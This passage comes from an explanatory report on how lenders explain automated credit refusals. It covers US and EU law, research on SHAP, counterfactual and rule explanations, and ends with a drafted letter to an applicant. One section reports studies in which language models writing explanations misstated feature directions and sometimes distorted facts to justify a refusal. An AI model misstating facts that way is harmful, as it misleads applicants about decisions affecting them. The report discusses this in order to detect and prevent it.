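The withdrawal did not change the regulation. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, even for complex models, and this alone rules out choosing an inaccurate reason from a checklist. The CFPB amended Regulation B effective July 21, 2026, but the summary of the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes only to disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group without mentioning it), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. As of December 2026, a lender with a complex model must therefore still give A specific reasons, but it must work out how to find them without the two circulars.

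Better Markets, a campaign group, has accused another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, of issuing AI guidance for banks that ignores the risks of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

State law may add requirements that Regulation B lacks. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that under a law taking effect on January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. Under such a law, A would see "income 30, debt 20, years in job 2". These absolute values describe A, but they don't give the limits within which the refusal holds.

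### The right to an explanation in the EU

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It also mentions a right to an explanation, but the binding articles do not use those words, so legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

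The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

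A court in Vienna then had to decide what else the company had to tell CK. The court's expert wanted her to receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. This would have been close to a complete absolute explanation.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, partly so that they can contest the decision. It did not adopt the expert's list. However complicated its model, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

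Under the judgment, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which neither of A's two letters provides.

The Court offered this as one possibility and left the decision to the Vienna court, so the judgment doesn't prohibit percentages or rules. A lender that followed the suggestion might write to A:

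> A computer program made this decision from your income (30), your debt (20) and your years in your job (2). Income and years in a job raise the score, and debt lowers it. We would have approved the loan if your income had been 37, or your debt had been 6, or you had been in your job for 7 years, with your other details unchanged.

A can learn from this notice what would have changed the result, but not which factor did most to separate A from the average applicant, or what the lender would decide about someone else. The notice also leaves out combined changes, such as an income of 34 with a debt of 14, which would have been enough and may be easier for A to reach than any of the three changes listed.

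A lender might object that such figures reveal its formula. From this notice, A could work out that 7 thousand more in income has the same effect as 14 thousand less in debt. The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule, as Austrian law did.

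### What legal experts thought of the explanations

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not assess any particular explanation method, but *The explanation dialogues* asked legal experts to judge several against the GDPR. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews with academics and professionals who work on law and AI. The experts considered a bank's fully automated decision on a credit application. They saw SHAP charts and contrastive explanations, which point to similar applicants with the opposite result.

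Overall, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, although they disagreed about the local SHAP charts. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Whether the experts thought an explanation complied depended closely on how well it would let someone exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision.

Nine carefully chosen experts can show where lawyers see problems, but not how courts will rule. The researchers also designed the study before the Court's judgment, when the AI Act was still a draft. Even so, contrastive explanations are close to the kind of information the Court later suggested, but the study gives no reason to assume they will always be enough.

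Under the experts' test, A's rule does have one advantage over the percentages. Suppose A earns 37, but the lender recorded 30 by mistake. A would notice the error on reading "refused because income is at most 30" and have grounds to contest the refusal. "Income 42%" would not reveal the error. The GDPR separately gives A the right to a copy of the recorded data, which would also show the mistake, but A would first need a reason to request it.

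### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not help if a loan officer reads A's score, considers the application and then makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that people or organizations make based on a high-risk system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

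A's notice might read:

> Our scoring program gave your application 46 points, and we normally require 60. A loan officer considered this score and refused the loan. The main elements of the decision were your income, your debt and your years in your job.

Unlike the US notice, this one explains what the program and the person each did. But neither notice states how much each factor counted, over what range of values the refusal would still hold, or what would have changed the decision. Article 86 does not define "main elements", so a lender could argue that percentages, a rule or a plain list would be enough.

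BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organizations, argues that the Court's reading of the GDPR should guide Article 86 too. It calls for official guidelines and warns that without them the right could become a formality. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the two rights do not overlap.

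It is unclear whether A could use Article 86 in December 2026. Most of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for the right to an explanation. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions.

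But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed provisions include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For credit scoring, these rules apply only from December 2, 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes credit scoring. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument seems more likely to succeed, because the right depends on the system being classified as high-risk.

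Waiting until December 2027 may not help A either. Under the amending law (EUR-Lex), the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A private lender that keeps its old scoring model might therefore never owe A an explanation under Article 86.

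## How can the two be combined or reworded so that fewer readers are misled?

The laws described in the previous section set a minimum, so a lender can tell A more. It could send both explanations, draw them in one chart, add reference values, or reword each sentence to prevent the most likely misreadings. Researchers have tried versions of all these remedies, but they have measured whether people like the result more often than whether fewer people misread it.

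### Choosing a second explanation

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) argues that a second explanation should correct what readers are likely to infer wrongly from the first. In its example, a model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most, so the patient might think lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. By itself, the counterfactual could make the patient think those two features matter most, and the attribution corrects that.

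Their framework starts with a table of what each type of explanation states and leaves out. These entries are the most relevant to A:

| Explanation | What it states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each feature's contribution to one prediction | How features interact, and which matter most overall |
| Counterfactual or decision surface | Changes that would alter one prediction | How changes would affect other predictions |
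| Rules or trees that imitate a model | The model's approximate overall behaviour | How closely the rules match the model, and how features relate |
| Analysis of the data | How common each value is | How this affects predictions |

A good second explanation adds something that the first one lacks, and it may have a different level of detail, such as the whole model instead of one case. It should repeat little, but share enough context for readers to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues express this as a formula, in which H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with the first:

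information gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

The overlap between the two explanations should be small but not zero. The paper suggests estimating H from features such as an explanation's length, but it gives no procedure for measuring the overlap, so two designers could score the same pair differently.

The framework classes rules and counterfactuals as largely redundant when used together, because both concern the feature values that determine a result. This is true of the lender's small decision tree, from which A can read that an income above 30 leads to approval. But the limits in A's rule for the loan formula are not the values A needed for approval, so a lender that dropped the counterfactual as redundant would leave A without those values. The framework may omit this difference because the table has no entry for a rule about a single case.

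The paper contains no test with readers, but Xuan and colleagues planned to study whether pairs of explanations prevent more misconceptions than a disclaimer about each explanation's limits. They expect disclaimers to work poorly because an explanation leaves out too much to list. The later *Explanation Navigator* experiment offers some support for this view, because people often read too much into its SHAP charts despite a short note about what the charts convey.

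### Drawing the rule and the contributions together

*Fiper* combines both kinds of explanation in one chart. Each row is a feature, and the features with the largest SHAP contributions come first. Colours on the left show whether a feature pushed towards or against the prediction. On the right, a small plot shows how the feature's values are spread across the dataset. A diamond marks the applicant's value, and a yellow bar covers the range in the rule.

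Applicant D's chart would rank debt second, with a contribution of −18 points but no yellow bar, and years in job third, with −9 points and a bar. D could see that debt lowered the score even though the rule doesn't depend on it, two facts that seem to conflict when they arrive in separate letters. But if D didn't know what the bar meant, debt could still look decisive because it ranks second.

The developers tested the chart with 15 master's students in data science. Each student also used two displays of the rule alone, one in plain text and one made of graphic blocks. With each display, the students worked through three cases. For each case, they listed the features in the rule, looked for conditions that made no difference, and chose the most relevant condition. They made fewer errors with the combined chart but took longer, and ten preferred it overall.

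This result is partly due to the questions asked. The combined chart ranks the features, which helps readers find the most relevant condition. The other two displays did not rank them. None of the questions asked what the model would decide for someone else, which is the main thing a rule can show.

The chart can also hide part of a rule. In the paper's example from a German credit dataset, the chart for one applicant highlights conditions on length of employment, loan purpose and age. The text version of the same rule has ten conditions, seven of which exclude a category, such as owning a home. A reader who saw only the three highlighted conditions would think the rule covered more people than it does.

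*XALIGN*, by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, is a display for analysts inspecting a whole model. It divides each feature's values into bins and colours each bin by its average attribution, showing three attribution methods side by side. The size of a square on each bin shows how many of the model's rules use those values.

On the German credit data, all three attribution methods and the rules linked savings under 100 marks to bad credit. For other instalment plans, the attribution methods agreed with one another, but the rules linked the plans to the opposite outcome. An analyst who used only one kind of explanation would have missed this disagreement. A large square doesn't mean that the bin affects many people, because a rule that applies to three applicants counts as much as one that applies to three hundred.

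Three experts tried *XALIGN* on weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the influential features and that the display would help them avoid overtrusting a model. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The weather expert, who knew less about explainable AI, had more trouble connecting the rules with the attributions. An applicant would probably find this harder still, so *XALIGN* is better suited to checking an explanation before the lender sends it.

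### Adding values that readers know

A simpler remedy is to keep the contributions and show each feature's value beside something familiar. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports a study in which 15 cardiovascular professionals saw three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the Anchors rule last. The rule contained only two lab values and covered any risk from 67% to 100%, and many participants said it told them nothing new.

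Adding the normal ranges that some participants requested would give the SHAP chart two reference points, the normal range and the average reading in the model's dataset. That average was not necessarily healthy, because 95 of the 173 observations came from patients whose condition had worsened. If a reading was above the normal range but below the average, SHAP might show it as lowering the risk. The chart would have to label both references.

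Eight participants wanted a combination of methods. One suggested showing SHAP by default and letting users click to see counterfactuals. Six people first mistook the three counterfactual scenarios for measurements taken over time, and one doctor worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. The researchers learned from these interviews what clinicians want and what confuses them, but they did not test whether a combined display would be easier to understand.

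Written explanations can include values too. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used a fixed template to turn SHAP results into sentences such as "their age of 40.00 is less than average". The template first lists the features that support the prediction, then those that "detracted from" it, so readers can tell the direction of each contribution. Under this template, a refusal letter to applicant F would give the high debt as the reason and mention separately that the good income counted against refusal.

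The examples also show how a template can be unclear. They omit the average, so readers can't tell whether 40 is slightly or far below it. One gives a customer's tenure as 6487.79 without a unit. Others describe categories the customer is not in, such as "not Month-to-month", when the actual contract type would be clearer.

A follow-up study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), tested such sentences with 126 readers and compared two models. The researchers chose one model's features only for their predictive value, and the other's also for how well people understood them. In the medical data, for example, the second model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements.

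When participants rated explanations one at a time, their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. When they chose between two explanations of the same case, they preferred the one with more familiar features about 65% of the time for telephone customers and 72% for medical data. The models were about equally accurate. Both versions described numbers as above or below average, so the study supports using familiar features but does not show whether comparing numbers with an average helps.

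*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing added context. Eighty people who knew little about AI or insurance saw each feature's SHAP contribution to a car insurance price on a separate card. Some versions added context, including an introduction to how the system set prices, an actuary's note on each feature, and a card stating that gender did not affect the price. Some versions let users sort the cards and see the price for other feature values. Participants then judged 22 statements as true or false, or answered "I don't know".

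| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Context raised the average number of correct answers by 1.15, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Exploration did not improve understanding. Both additions significantly increased satisfaction, so a lender that only asked customers whether they liked the new display would overestimate how much it helped them understand.

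The test may have put exploration at a disadvantage. The researchers asked which features affected the price, in which direction, and whether the effects would differ for someone else. They didn't ask what the price would be if a feature had a different value, which the exploration pages showed. They also tested the three kinds of context together, so we can't tell from the result whether the introduction, the actuary's notes or the card about gender helped most.

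### Reporting importance and utility

Another option is to replace each contribution with the two numbers proposed in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*. With the same ranges as before, the contextual importance of A's income is 100 / 200 = 0.5, because income alone can move the score by 100 of the 200 points that all three features can move it together. Contextual utility measures how favourable the applicant's current value is:

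contextual utility = (current output − worst output when only this feature varies) / (best − worst output when only this feature varies)

With A's debt and years in job fixed, the lowest income (15) gives a score of 16 and the highest (65) gives 116. The contextual utility of A's income is therefore (46 − 16) / (116 − 16) = 0.3.

A could read this as "income can move your score by 100 points, and yours is 30% of the way from the worst value to the best". If the lender also marks the cut-off of 60, which is 44% of the way up, A can see how much further the income has to rise. On a scale from 15 to 65, 44% corresponds to an income of 37, which is the figure A needs and can't get from contribution shares.

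Like importance, utility depends on the chosen range. With a maximum income of 115, A's utility would fall to 0.15, so the lender would have to print the ranges.

The same paper also combines the two numbers into an influence score by subtracting 0.5 from the utility and multiplying the result by the importance. A's scores are −0.10 for income, 0 for debt and −0.12 for years in job. In effect, they compare A with someone in the middle of every range, who has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 10 years in the job. Debt scores 0 because A's debt is also 20. The paper argues that a fixed midpoint has a clearer meaning than an average from the data, but A would still have to know which one the lender used.

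The two numbers are less useful if the lender applies them to the decision. At the second lender from earlier, A would have to change two features to get the loan, so changing any one leaves the refusal in place. All three features would therefore have an importance of zero, even though together they determined the result. The paper's experiments concern the numbers themselves, so they don't show whether applicants would find two numbers per feature easier to understand than one.

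### Rewording the percentages and the rule

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, built around five choices that can change the result, including the reference and the meaning of an absent feature. It treats dependence on a baseline as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present one result as the only correct one.

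The checklist is for researchers, and a refused applicant does not need all ten items. For the loan formula, the lender mainly needs to say that it explained the score, not the decision, and that it compared A with the average applicant. It doesn't need to explain separately how it treated absent features.

The survey also lists false claims from published papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Income contributed −10 points to A's score, but another thousand of income would add 2 points. Giving the contribution in points is clearer than giving a percentage, but readers could make this mistake unless the letter also explains how changing a feature would affect the score.

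The following replacements address the misreadings described in earlier sections:

| Original wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| Income 42% (applicant A) | Your income is 30, and the average is 35. This lowered your score by 10 points, which is 42% of the 24 points between you and the average applicant. |
| Income 26% (applicant F) | Your income is above average and raised your score by 10 points. It was not a reason for the refusal. |
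| Refused because income is at most 30, debt at least 20 and years in job at most 6 | We refuse everyone who meets all three conditions. We also refuse many people who do not. |
| Precision 95% | We refused 190 of the 200 past applicants who met these conditions. |

A rule should also come with a sentence about what happens just outside it. The lender that uses the loan formula could add "with an income of 31, we would still have refused you", while the lender that uses the small decision tree would add "with an income of 31, we would have approved you". Without that sentence, the two lenders' rules are identical.

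These wordings are based on how the explanations work and on mistakes that readers have made. None of the studies above tested them, so a lender should try them on applicants before relying on them.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

A lender could also ask a language model to turn the output of SHAP or Anchors into ordinary prose. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs SHAP, LIME and Anchors on each case, selects one automatically, and writes a version for an engineer, a specialist or someone without technical knowledge. SHAP explanations received the highest satisfaction scores, but those scores came from a language model simulating readers.

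Choosing a method separately for each case creates another risk. One applicant could receive a letter listing feature contributions and the next a letter giving a rule, both in the same friendly prose. If they compared letters, they would be unlikely to notice that the two answered different questions.

Prose can be easier to follow than a chart and still be wrong. *NEURON* (2026), a system that writes clinical explanations from SHAP results, scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. Its prose also covered most of the features behind the prediction, with a coverage score of 0.942, but an explanation can mention a feature and describe its effect incorrectly.

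*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured such errors by checking whether the prose gave each feature's value, direction and rank correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on the model. The two small models in the study got the direction right only 71% to 76% of the time, and the two most expensive models were the most accurate.

Directions were least accurate on the German credit data. Three facts that sound bad had counted in the applicant's favour, according to SHAP: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a "critical" credit history. These accounted for 43% of the direction errors on that dataset. The study attributes the errors to a language model's expectations sometimes overriding the SHAP result, and to the model sometimes distorting the facts to justify an unfavourable decision. Similarly, a letter to F might describe the above-average income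 as a weakness because the lender refused the loan.

The errors also affected some groups more than others, because the values that triggered them were more common in those groups. An average accuracy figure would not show this.

Automatic checks can catch some mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the prose and compares them with the SHAP table, and another sends back corrections. But text that passes all three checks can still mislead. "Your low income was the main reason, so raising it to the average will get you the loan" gives the correct rank and direction for A, but an average income would raise the score only to 56.

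These error rates are for prose based on SHAP. Prose based on a rule could go wrong in other ways, for example by leaving out a condition. Without the limit on years in job, A's rule would no longer hold for everyone it covers. For a model with three features, the lender can avoid these risks by using fixed sentences and inserting the numbers automatically.

### A new letter for applicant A

The letter below uses fixed sentences of this kind. It starts with the facts about A, so that A can spot an error, and then gives the changes that would have led to approval, since many applicants want to reapply. Later it compares A with the average applicant and states the rule, each with a sentence to prevent its most likely misreading. If tests showed the letter was too long, the lender could move the rule to a separate page, because A needs it least when planning a new application.

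> **Our decision.** We have refused your loan application. Our computer program gave it 46 points, and we approve applications with 60 or more. The program used your income (30 thousand), your debt (20 thousand) and your time in your job (2 years). Please tell us if any of these is wrong. **What would have changed the decision.** We would have approved the loan if your income had been 37 thousand, or your debt had been 6 thousand, or you had been in your job for 7 years, with your other details unchanged. An income of 34 thousand combined with a debt of 14 thousand would also have been enough. If you start a new job, your years in the job go back to zero, and you would then need an income of 40 thousand with your present debt. **How you compare with the average applicant.** The average applicant scores 70 points, which is 24 more than you. Your lower income (30 thousand instead of 35) accounts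 for 10 of those points (42%), your higher debt (20 thousand instead of 12) for 8 (33%), and your shorter time in your job (2 years instead of 4) for 6 (25%). These figures do not show which change would be easiest for you or would lead to approval. **Who else we would refuse.** With our current program, we refuse everyone who has an income of 30 thousand or less, a debt of 20 thousand or more, and 6 years or less in their job. Not meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee approval. For example, we would still have refused you with an income of 31 thousand, because you would have scored 48 points.
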